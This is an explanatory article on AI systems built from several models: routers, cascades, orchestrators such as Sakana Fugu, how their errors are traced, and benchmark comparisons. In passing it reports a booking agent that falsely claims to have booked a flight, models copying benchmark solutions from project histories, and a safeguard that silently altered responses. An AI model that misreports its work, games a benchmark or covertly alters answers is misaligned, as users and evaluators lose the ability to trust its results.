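# AI systems built from many models: how they work, how their errors are traced and how they are evaluated

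## What counts as one system made of many models?

A collective AI system is software in which several AI models contribute to one output. The user asks a question and reads one answer, and may never learn that one model picked which other model would reply, or that a third sent the first draft back. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This ability lets them write answers, plans, code, or criticism of another model's work. Between the user and the working models there is usually a mediating layer, which decides which model works, on what, and which results to pass on. The models that carry out its assignments are the workers. A component is anything that an engineer could replace or test separately, such as a model in a given role, a document search, or a checking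 program.

The usual name for the wider family, "compound AI system", comes from a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to any system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", whether these are repeated calls to a model, retrievers that look up documents, or external tools. Its case for building such systems is partly economic. In a hypothetical example, the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. Generating many candidate programs with the same model and testing each one might raise it to 80%. Google's AlphaCode 2 used this approach, generating up to a million candidates per problem and filtering them. A system can also look up fresh information and filter what a model writes, and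 its developer can spend more or less on each answer.

The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) notes that researchers often use "compound AI system" interchangeably with "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program". In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) apply the term to document retrieval, tool-using agents and models that handle images. That is too broad for questions about how models work together. "Collective system" refers more narrowly to several models, with or without tools, whose interaction produces the output of one system.

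### What the term leaves out

An LLM that can search the web is not yet a collective system. *Building effective agents*, a developers' guide first published by Anthropic in December 2024, calls a model with retrieval, tools and memory an "augmented LLM" and treats it as the building block for larger systems. Zaharia and colleagues would count it as a compound system. Their examples include AlphaGeometry, which pairs one language model with a symbolic mathematics engine. AlphaCode 2 also meets the narrower definition of a collective system, because it uses some models to write programs and others to score them.

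Each model in a role counts as one component, even if the same trained model fills several roles. Two copies of the same LLM, one instructed to write and the other to find faults, are two components because an engineer can replace either without changing the other. Drawing 32 answers from one model and keeping the most common one is a borderline case. The runs all use the same model in the same role and never interact, but a rule still has to combine their answers.

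Mixture-of-experts networks cause more confusion, because they are described in nearly the same vocabulary as collective systems. Many large language models have layers that contain parallel sub-networks, called "experts", and a small gating function (engineers often call this a router, too) that sends each token through a few of them. The experts learn together in one training run. None of them can answer a question alone, they pass nothing readable to each other, and none can be replaced with another company's model. The parts of a collective system mostly come from separate training runs and exchange text. This difference affects how the whole system can be improved. Backpropagation, the standard training method, uses the error in a network's output to calculate how to adjust every weight, and it needs every step from input to output to be differentiable. As Zaharia and colleagues point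 out, a search engine or a code interpreter in the middle of the system is not differentiable, so backpropagation can't train the whole system. A worker in a collective system can itself be a mixture-of-experts network.

Populations of independent agents, such as bots that trade in a market, are at the other extreme. Formal definitions do not always separate these populations from collective systems. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) defines a multi-agent system as S = (𝒜, ℰ, 𝒞, 𝒢, Π): a set of agents, the environment they share, a protocol for their messages, a topology of who can communicate with whom, and the policies by which they collaborate. The survey discusses both teams of coding agents and simulated communities of characters, and both fit this definition. A collective system must also produce one output for one user, and someone must be able to judge whether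 that output is good.

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1970s Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system at Carnegie Mellon University, used specialist programs for sounds, words and syntax that read from and wrote to a shared "blackboard" until they had interpreted the sentence. Marvin Minsky, in *The Society of Mind* (1986), argued that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. In the 1990s machine-learning researchers developed ensembles, sets of predictors that vote or average their outputs and are often more accurate than a typical member alone.

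### The basic forms

*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) represents a system as a graph G = (V, E). Each node in V is a module, typically an LLM with a prompt template, and each edge (u, v) in E passes the output of u to v as an input. One node holds the user's question and has no incoming edges, another produces the final output and has no outgoing edges, and the graph contains no loops. The basic forms of these systems differ in which edges exist and who chooses them.

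A router sends each request to one worker. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI has since removed much of this routing. A December 2025 update ended the automatic switch to reasoning for users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, the fastest setting does not automatically move hard requests to a higher level of thinking, according to a later OpenAI help page, though ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. A product can therefore gain or lose a router while its name and text box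 stay the same.

In a chain, each model works on the previous model's output. In an example from Anthropic, one call writes marketing copy and the next translates it. Developers fix the order in advance, and ordinary code can check the text between calls.

Independent workers answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, and an aggregator, which may be a rule or another model, combines their answers into one. The simplest aggregator is a majority vote over samples; when all the samples come from one model, researchers call the method self-consistency. Google used a variant for Gemini's launch results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The system sampled 32 answers with written reasoning and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed; otherwise it returned an answer produced without written reasoning. In Microsoft's Model Council feature, GPT and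 Claude each write a full report on the same question, and the user receives both reports and a summary of where they agree and differ, instead of a single combined answer.

Peers see each other's answers. In a debate, for example, three models might each solve a mathematics problem, read the other two solutions, and revise their own, sometimes for several rounds. If each of N peers can message every other, the graph of who can message whom has N(N − 1) directed links, which is six for three peers and ninety for ten. The system still has to combine the answers from the last round into one, often by a vote.

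An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to workers, and controls what each worker sees. Anthropic gives the example of a coding product that must change several files, where nobody can say which files, or how many, until a model has looked at the request. Such a system does not fit a fixed graph, because the orchestrator draws the edges as it goes. Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a bank's version: the orchestration layer divides a loan application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, and validates the results before they enter the shared record. Sakana AI's Fugu, which looks to a customer like one model, belongs here as well. (The five architectures that Kim and colleagues compared, one of them a single agent, divide the territory slightly differently.)

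Developers can add a checker to any of these. A checker looks for errors made by other components and corrects or rejects them. In Microsoft's Critique feature, GPT writes a research report and Claude reviews and strengthens it before the user sees it.

Being mediated and being collective are separate properties. A router on its own is mediated but barely collective, since a single worker writes each answer. In chains and debates, several models shape the answer, but in their pure form no layer decides anything while the models work. A vote is mediated only at the end, by the aggregator. An orchestrator with workers is both mediated and collective, as are most products, because developers combine the forms. Qi and colleagues accordingly treat routing as a mechanism within a larger orchestration structure, not as an alternative to it.

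### One question through a small system

One example is a question-answering system with a router, two solvers and a checker. Solver A is a fast, cheap model that answers directly. Solver B is slower and can run code. The router reads each question and sends it to one of the solvers. The checker then reads the question and the draft answer. If it accepts the draft, the system sends it to the user. If it rejects the draft, it gives a reason, and the system sends the question and the reason to the other solver. The checker reads the second draft too, and if it also rejects that one, the system declines to answer.

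A user asks how many days there are from 20 February to 10 March 2028. The run leaves this record:

| Step | Component | What it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router | The question | Short factual question; send to Solver A |
| 2 | Solver A | The question | 18 days: eight to the end of February, then ten |
| 3 | Checker | The question and the draft "18 days" | Reject: 2028 is a leap year, so February has 29 days |
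| 4 | Solver B | The question and the checker's reason | Runs a date calculation; 19 days |
| 5 | Checker | The question and the draft "19 days" | Accept |

The user sees only "19 days". The table is a trace, a record of every step of a run that shows which component acted, what it was given and what it produced. The third column is easy to leave out of a log, but without it nobody could tell whether Solver B reached 19 by itself or after a hint about the leap year.

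### Testing the whole and testing the parts

An end-to-end test measures only the final output. For the small system, testers enter a few hundred questions with known answers and count how many it answers correctly. A component test measures one component in isolation. Testers give the router questions for which they already know the better solver, and they give each solver questions directly. They give the checker a mix of good and wrong drafts, then count the errors it misses and the good drafts it rejects.

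A model in a product nearly always runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, its memory and the loop in which it acts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. The guide also distinguishes the trace from the outcome. A booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and an end-to-end test that reads only the closing message would pass it.

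End-to-end scores also give little information about causes. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers of coding agents who see a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why. They recommend keeping the large benchmarks and adding small checks on intermediate steps. One such check asks the agent about today's weather and passes it only if it called the live search tool. This tests one step while the rest of the system is running, so it falls between a component test and an end-to-end test. Mullen and Gunderman write about single agents, but in a system with several models, the cause could be in more places.

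Splitting the work among components creates three problems, all of which appear in the leap-year question. One is that the group may not help at all. The small system made five model calls to count nineteen days, and Solver B alone would probably have needed one or two. The Gemini result raises the same doubt. Zaharia and colleagues report that Gemini scored 90.04% on MMLU with its 32-sample procedure and 83.7% with a conventional prompt containing five worked examples. GPT-4 scored 86.4% with the conventional prompt, so which model looks better depends on the procedure. Because the prompts differed as well as the number of calls, the figures cannot show how much the extra calls contributed. A fairer test is a comparison on a matched budget, in which both systems may use the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens or calls. Anthropic advises that one well-prepared call is usually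 enough for many applications, though it bases this on work with customers rather than a controlled comparison.

Responsibility for an error can also be hard to assign. Suppose the checker had accepted the first draft, and the user had read "18 days". Solver A made the arithmetic mistake, but the router could have sent the question to the solver that runs code, and the checker's job was to stop drafts like this one. Failure attribution means finding the component and the step responsible for a failed run. The target is often the decisive error, a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here three steps meet that definition. Attribution is harder in longer runs because, as Qi and colleagues describe, a local mistake can pass through many rounds of messages until its origin is hard to see.

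The remaining problem is whether tests of the parts carry over to the whole. The inputs used to test a component may not resemble those it receives in use. The checker might catch nine in ten of the errors that testers plant in sample drafts and still miss most of Solver A's real ones, particularly if both run on the same underlying model and miscount February in the same way. Test results can also become outdated. If an engineer replaces Solver A with a more accurate model, the checker receives drafts with fewer and perhaps subtler errors, so its old test score no longer applies.

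## How does a mediating layer choose which models do the work?

In the leap-year example, the router sent the question to the cheap solver, which got it wrong, though nobody could have been certain of that beforehand. A mediating layer usually has to choose a worker based only on the question, so developers either train it to predict how well each worker will do, or let it try a worker and check the result.

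### Routers and cascades

A predictive router converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its content, and uses them to estimate the probability qⱼ that each worker j would answer correctly. It then picks the worker with the highest value of qⱼ − λcⱼ, where cⱼ is the worker's price and λ, which users never see, is the amount of accuracy the developer will give up to save one unit of price. Suppose Solver A has a 0.80 chance of being right at a price of 1, and Solver B has a 0.86 chance at a price of 5. With λ = 0.01, the values are 0.79 and 0.81, so the router picks B. With λ = 0.02, they are 0.78 and 0.76, so it picks A.

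The cleanest way to get these estimates is to run every worker on the same questions with known answers, but this is expensive. A company with a live product can also learn from its users. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI kept training its router on three signals: when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. These signals are plentiful but incomplete, because a user who gets a poor answer from the fast model usually doesn't find out what the slow one would have written. The card also states that once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled the remaining requests, regardless of the question.

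A cascade gives every question to a cheap model first, scores the answer, and passes the question to a more expensive model if the score falls below a threshold, so it doesn't have to predict which model a question needs. The score might come from running a program's tests, from a checker, or from asking the cheap model several times and measuring how often its answers agree. The leap-year system is a cascade with a router in front.

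If the cheap model costs c_A per question, the scoring costs s, the expensive model costs c_B, and the cascade escalates a share e of the questions, the expected cost per question is

E[C] = c_A + s + e·c_B.

With c_A = 1, s = 0.5, c_B = 10 and e = 0.3, this comes to 4.5, less than half the price of always using the expensive model. The saving disappears when e reaches 1 − (c_A + s)/c_B, which is 0.85 here. In a longer cascade, each further model adds its cost multiplied by the share of questions that reach it.

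A cascade's accuracy depends mostly on its scorer. Suppose the scorer accepts 70% of the cheap model's answers, 90% of the accepted answers are right, and the expensive model gets 60% of the escalated questions right. The system then answers 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of questions correctly. The expensive model's average benchmark score would be too high to use here because the escalated questions are mostly the hard ones. A cascade has better information than a router because it has an actual answer to examine, but users with hard questions must wait for both models.

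### How much a router can gain

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly, model B 65%, and both are right on 50%. Then only A is right on 20%, only B on 15%, and neither on the remaining 15%. A router that always picked a correct model when there was one would score 50 + 20 + 15 = 85%, which is the most any router could achieve by choosing between these two models.

A real router makes mistakes, but they affect the score only on the 35% of questions that exactly one model gets right. If it picks the right model for a share p of those questions, the system scores 50 + 35p. Always using A scores 70%, so the router improves on that only if p exceeds 20/35, or about 57%. Choosing at random scores only 67.5%. In general, p must exceed a/(a + b), where a is the share of questions that only A gets right and b the share that only B gets right.

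The overlap between the models' correct answers matters as much as their scores. If A and B keep their 70% and 65% but are both right on 60% of questions, a perfect router reaches only 75%, and the break-even point rises to 67%. A router gains little from adding a strong model that succeeds and fails on the same questions as the existing one.

Trained routers sometimes do worse than choosing a model at random. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several mediating layers on the same pool of seven models. RouterDC, a router from earlier research, scored 0.28 on RLPR, a set of general reasoning questions, while random choice scored 0.32. The paper also calculated a ceiling for the pool by counting a question as solved if any of the seven models solved it. Its own system came close to this ceiling on three of four benchmarks. Such ceilings are somewhat too high, though, because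 they include lucky answers. On a four-option exam, seven models that guessed independently would produce at least one correct answer 87% of the time (1 − 0.75⁷), but no router could reliably pick a model that had guessed correctly.

### Orchestrators that write a workflow

An orchestrator can in principle exceed the router's ceiling, because one worker can build on or repair another's work. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write a complete plan for each question. The plan consists of three lists of equal length: the subtasks in plain English, the ID number of the worker assigned to each one, and an access list showing which earlier results each worker may read.

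In one of their examples, the task is to write a program that counts certain stretches of a list of numbers. The Conductor's plan has two steps:

| Step | Subtask | Worker number | Access list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop an efficient algorithm | 2 | Nothing |
| 2 | Implement the previous worker's algorithm in Python | 0 | All earlier results |

Ordinary software then calls worker 2, pastes its answer into the request to worker 0, and returns worker 0's program to the user. With other access lists, the same format can describe a chain, a set of independent attempts, or a tree in which one worker merges the results of several others. The plans averaged three steps, out of a maximum of five.

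Choosing workers is only part of the job. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters, and by the end of training it divided the work among the same models in the same proportions as the larger one. The larger one still scored higher on coding problems, which the researchers attribute to its better-written instructions.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on how much reasoning the worker models are allowed. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, GPT-5 alone scored 46.7% and the Conductor scored 66.7% when the models' reasoning was restricted, a difference of six problems. When all the models could use their full reasoning budgets, GPT-5 scored 90.8% and the Conductor 93.3%, a difference of less than one problem.

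Trinity, which Xu and colleagues built, chooses a model one turn at a time. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and everything written so far, and a small layer added to it picks one of the seven models and one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out the task, and a verifier accepts the result or asks for a revision. The run ends when a verifier accepts the result, or after five turns.

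Xu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the roles but sent every turn to one fixed model. Trinity averaged 70.4 over four benchmarks, and the best fixed model, GPT-5, averaged 66.0. GPT-5 led on two of the benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other two, so picking the better model for each benchmark would have averaged 69.1. A simple lookup by type of question could therefore account for 3.1 points of Trinity's 4.4-point lead. Trinity has the information needed for such a lookup, since a linear classifier could perfectly separate the four benchmarks using the same internal numbers that Trinity's added layer reads. On RLPR, always calling Gemini beat Trinity, 43.0 to 40.7.

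A mediating layer that decides turn by turn can react to what the workers produce, whereas one that plans in advance cannot, though it is simpler to train and run. Nielsen and colleagues added a variant in which the Conductor may call itself, read the result of its first plan and write another. On BigCodeBench, where GPT-5 did unexpectedly badly, this raised the score from 37.8 to 40.0 with less than twice as many calls. In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) instead have the orchestrator write the whole workflow in a single step, without ever seeing intermediate results, which they argue makes it consider the system as a whole. They also let the user limit the orchestrator to at most one sub-agent, because in their pilot experiments coordination often helped little, even on hard competition mathematics.

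### Sakana Fugu

Trinity and the Conductor both came from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, which turned them into a product called Sakana Fugu in June 2026. The product's pool of workers includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It launched in two versions: Fugu, a router based on Trinity, and Fugu-Ultra, which is based on the Conductor and writes workflows.

In Fugu, described in Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), a pre-trained language model processes the request, and its internal activity at one position in the text forms a vector h, called a hidden state. A small layer called the selection head turns h into one score per worker, and workers with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The language model doesn't have to generate any text, so the choice adds little delay. Unlike Trinity, Fugu gives the chosen worker only the request, without a role.

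Training has two stages. In the first, Sakana AI ran every worker several times on a large collection of questions with known answers. For question i and worker j this gives an average reward r̄ᵢⱼ, and a softmax function turns the averages into target probabilities:

pᵢ(j) = exp(r̄ᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ᵢₖ/τ).

The temperature τ sets how strongly the target favours the best worker. Take three workers with average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the targets are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002. With τ = 1, they are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19, so the best worker's target is only about twice the worst's. Training then moves the head's probabilities towards these targets by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Because the targets cover every worker and not only the winner, the head also learns that the second worker is nearly as good and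 the third is far worse. Along with the head, Sakana AI adjusts a small number of scaling factors inside the language model and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

Single questions are a poor guide to long coding sessions, in which a model edits files, runs programs and reads error messages. Some models plan well but handle tools badly. The second stage therefore uses complete tasks from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, with a reward of 1 if the task ends in success and 0 if it doesn't. The method, sep-CMA-ES, is an evolutionary one:

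1. Start from the current parameters θ and make a population of copies, each with different random changes z.
2. Let each copy choose the workers in a set of complete tasks, and repeat the runs to reduce the effect of luck.
3. Rank the copies by the share of tasks that succeeded.
4. Form the next version from a weighted average of the best copies' changes, θ′ = θ + σD Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ, where σ and D control the size of the changes and better copies get larger weights wⱼ.

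Training with sep-CMA-ES doesn't require working out which choice in a long session led to a good result. It needs many runs, but it has only a few thousand parameters to search. In the Trinity experiments, it scored 0.615 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 0.592 for supervised training and 0.253 for REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

Fugu chooses a model anew at each turn of a session, so a "single-worker" router can still combine the work of several models. In one task from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, Fugu assigned GPT-5.5 to set up a merge of two versions of a program. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8, which rechecked the setup and resolved the conflict.

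Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps in the Conductor's format, with subtasks, worker numbers and access lists. Its training reward has three levels. A plan that the software cannot read gets 0. A readable plan that leads to a wrong answer gets 0.5, and one that leads to the right answer gets 1. For each question Fugu-Ultra writes a group of plans, and the training compares each plan's reward with the group's average:

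Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

If four plans earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the values of A are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the successful plan more likely and the unreadable one less likely. If all four succeed, their rewards are equal and provide no training signal. The reward does not penalize extra calls. It also does not distinguish a bad plan from a good plan that a worker carried out badly, since both get 0.5.

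When workers use tools, access lists also control which of each other's actions they can see. Within a workflow, Fugu-Ultra hides these actions by default to avoid what Sakana AI's technical report calls "orchestration collapse", in which later workers follow the direction set by the first and contribute little. Once the workflow ends, workers in later workflows can see its record, so they don't have to find the same files again.

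Fugu-Ultra asked Gemini and GPT for separate answers to a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might & Magic III*. Gemini got a defence statistic wrong and GPT misapplied a rule, so a router could not have produced a correct answer by choosing between them. A second Gemini call read both answers and combined the parts that were right. Sakana AI selected this example and gives no figure for how often such repairs succeed.

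### Fugu against its own workers

The most relevant comparison for a mediating layer is with the best of the models it can call. The Sakana AI technical report gives scores for three of these models, and the table shows the highest of the three scores on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Content | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
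| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Harder programming problems | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about scientific charts | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
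| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking | Conversations with bank customers | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | Questions about long documents | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
| MRCRv2 | Finding passages in very long texts | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

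Fugu-Ultra beats the best worker on seven benchmarks, ties on one and loses on three. Fugu also wins seven, but two of its four losses are large. It is 8.2 points behind GPT-5.5 on MRCRv2 and 10.2 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. On these figures, always calling Opus for that kind of work would have been much better than using the router. Several of the wins are tiny. The 0.2-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam amounts to five questions out of 2,500.

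The columns also come from different testers. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, attributes all scores other than Fugu's to the models' providers. The technical report's appendix instead attributes some baselines to providers, some to public leaderboards and a few to Sakana AI's own runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, the providers reported the workers' scores, while Sakana AI ran Fugu in a minimal harness called Mini-SWE-agent. Fugu's poor result there could come from bad routing or from a less helpful harness.

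Sakana AI also repaired some of the tests before running Fugu. On LiveCodeBench, it changed the software that runs the programs so that one legitimate way of reading input no longer caused an error. On SciCode, it updated outdated packages that had made correct solutions fail. Both repairs sound reasonable, but the workers' scores on these benchmarks come from the outside testers Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, who may not have made the same repairs. LiveCodeBench Pro is a better comparison because Sakana AI ran the baselines itself. Fugu-Ultra leads there by 2.4 points, and Fugu is slightly behind GPT-5.5.

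None of these comparisons holds total computation equal. Sakana AI set every model to its maximum reasoning effort, but that setting applies to each call separately, and Fugu-Ultra can call several models while a worker answers alone. Part of Fugu-Ultra's advantage may come from using more computation.

Sakana AI's research example is even less conclusive. In AutoResearch, an AI agent repeatedly edits the training program of a small language model and keeps the changes that reduce its prediction error. After 123 experiments in each of three runs, Fugu-Ultra's mean error was 0.9774, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. The best single model's mean error was 0.9781, with a standard deviation of 0.0011. The difference of 0.0007 is smaller than either standard deviation, and three runs are far too few to show that it is real. The technical report also describes Fugu-Ultra as more consistent,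 but two of the three single models varied less between runs.

Fugu-Ultra's largest lead over a worker on the coding-agent tests is also weakened by faults in the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgment found 200 faulty tasks out of 731, and a separate review by experienced engineers found 249. Some tests reject correct programs for lacking details that were never in the instructions, and others accept incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Fugu-Ultra's lead of 4.5 points would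 be about 33 tasks, far fewer than the number of faulty ones, so the results cannot show whether the lead is real.

The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected mixed impressions from early users. Ethan Mollick, who often tests new models, found Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow" and its results acceptable. Other users praised its code reviews. One tester had it build a small game in 22 minutes for $7.32, while Opus 4.8 took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, though he preferred Opus's game. These are single trials, but they suggest that an orchestrator isn't always more expensive than a single model.

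Sakana AI has since added a second version of Fugu-Ultra, a cheaper Fugu Max with a larger pool that includes many open-weight models, and a version for cybersecurity, according to its product page, *Sakana Fugu*. By the company's count, the new Fugu-Ultra has the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which is an internal Sakana AI test. Under the pricing on the same page, customers of the basic Fugu pay according to the most expensive worker involved until January 2027, and a fixed rate afterwards, whichever models do the work. Sakana AI will then earn more when Fugu picks a cheaper worker. That need not make the answers worse, but it gives customers a reason to keep testing them.

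### Redirection for safety

Some mediating layers deliberately send a request to a less capable model. The main examples from 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Automated safety checks called classifiers examine every request, and if they block one, the company's next most capable model may answer it instead, according to an Anthropic help page. The user is supposed to see that this has happened. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switching for the newer Opus 5 and 5.5 in the company's apps and coding tools.

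Developers who call the models from their own software have to turn on fallback to another model. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, if a classifier blocks a request and the developer has named Opus 4.8 as the fallback, Anthropic's servers send the request to Opus 4.8 and mark the response to show this. Without a fallback, the developer gets a refusal and a code identifying the classifier. Fable 5 can also decline a request itself. Both cases carry the general label "refusal", so developers have to read the more detailed code to tell whether the mediating layer or the model declined.

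Redirection resembles a cascade in reverse, but its errors have different consequences. A missed dangerous request could do serious harm, while a false alarm gives a harmless user a weaker answer. Developers therefore have reason to accept many false alarms, which can outnumber correct detections when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 95% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it flags 95 dangerous and 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the redirected requests are harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards block harmless requests and says it is working to make the safeguards more precise.

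Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against distillation, the practice of training another model on a model's answers. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026), the safeguard altered responses to requests suspected of distillation without notifying the user. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, and in June 2026 Anthropic apologized and replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. However, a visible safeguard is easier to probe for people who want to get around it.

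Even visible redirection complicates testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A score from such a run would be labeled as Fable 5's but would measure Opus 4.8's performance. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, now supports these fallbacks and, according to the institute's documentation, records which model produced each response.

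## When do combined answers beat the best single answer?

A mediating layer can send the same question to several workers and combine their independent answers, instead of choosing one worker in advance. The oldest argument for combining answers is a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### The jury theorem

The theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. The majority of an odd number n of voters is then right with probability

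P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This probability approaches 1 as n grows. Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Three such voters would reach 78% and eleven would reach 92%. Below one half the effect reverses: if each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

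Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers, which can help the correct answer win a vote. With 40% of the votes, it wins if the wrong votes scatter over several answers but loses if they all go to the same one.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. If the five voters copy a single answer in half of all cases and vote independently in the other half, the majority is right 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 77% of the time. Extra voters help only in the independent half, so adding more cannot raise the accuracy above 85%.

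The correlation r between any two votes in this example is 0.5. Statisticians convert such a correlation into an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five votes at r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent votes, and a thousand count as just under 2. The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is exact for averages of equally noisy estimates but only a rough guide to majority votes. In the copying example, five voters do slightly worse than three independent ones.

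### Many samples from one model

In majority voting over samples from a model, each sample is a fresh draw, so the votes on a given question are independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. The theorem also requires p, the probability that a vote is correct, to be above one half on every question, but p varies from question to question.

Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of questions and with probability 0.4 on the other 40%, and that its wrong samples for a given question all give the same answer. A single sample is right 70% of the time. A vote over five samples is right 72% of the time, a vote over eleven 70%, and a vote over thousands only 60%. With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most common answer to every question, which is wrong for the harder 40%.

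In practice, a vote over a few samples can improve results by more than this. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed earlier experiments on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run averaged 67.0%, and a vote over five samples averaged 74.7%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the random part of the error in numerical estimates from the part that repeated sampling cannot remove. It tests 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. After subtracting a model's average error on each question within a run, the researchers found almost no correlation between the remaining errors of two samples (−0.01 to 0.03). The average errors of two different models, however, correlated at 0.83 across questions, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme quantities. At a correlation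 of 0.65, fifteen equally noisy models would count as about 1.5 independent ones. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

### What diversity costs

Combining different models should help if they make different mistakes, but a model can also be different because it is worse. For squared error, the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1995, makes this trade-off exact. If the true value is y, the estimates are fᵢ and their average is f̄, then

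(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

When a group's answer is the average of its members' estimates, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance between their estimates and the group's. Suppose the true value is 100 and three models estimate 88, 106 and 112, so the group's estimate is 102. The members' average squared error is 108 and their disagreement is 104, which leaves the group with a squared error of 4. The group is more accurate than even its best member, which estimated 106 and has a squared error of 36.

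Replacing the third model with one that estimates 142 raises disagreement from 104 to 504, but it raises the average error by more, from 108 to 648. Although the new group is far more diverse, its error is now 144, four times that of its best member.

This identity holds for any set of estimates, whether or not they are independent. Because disagreement can't be negative, the error of the averaged estimate is never larger than the average error of its members, though it can easily be larger than the best member's error. A majority vote can be less accurate than its average member, as in the example of the five voters with 40% accuracy.

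### How often models make the same mistake

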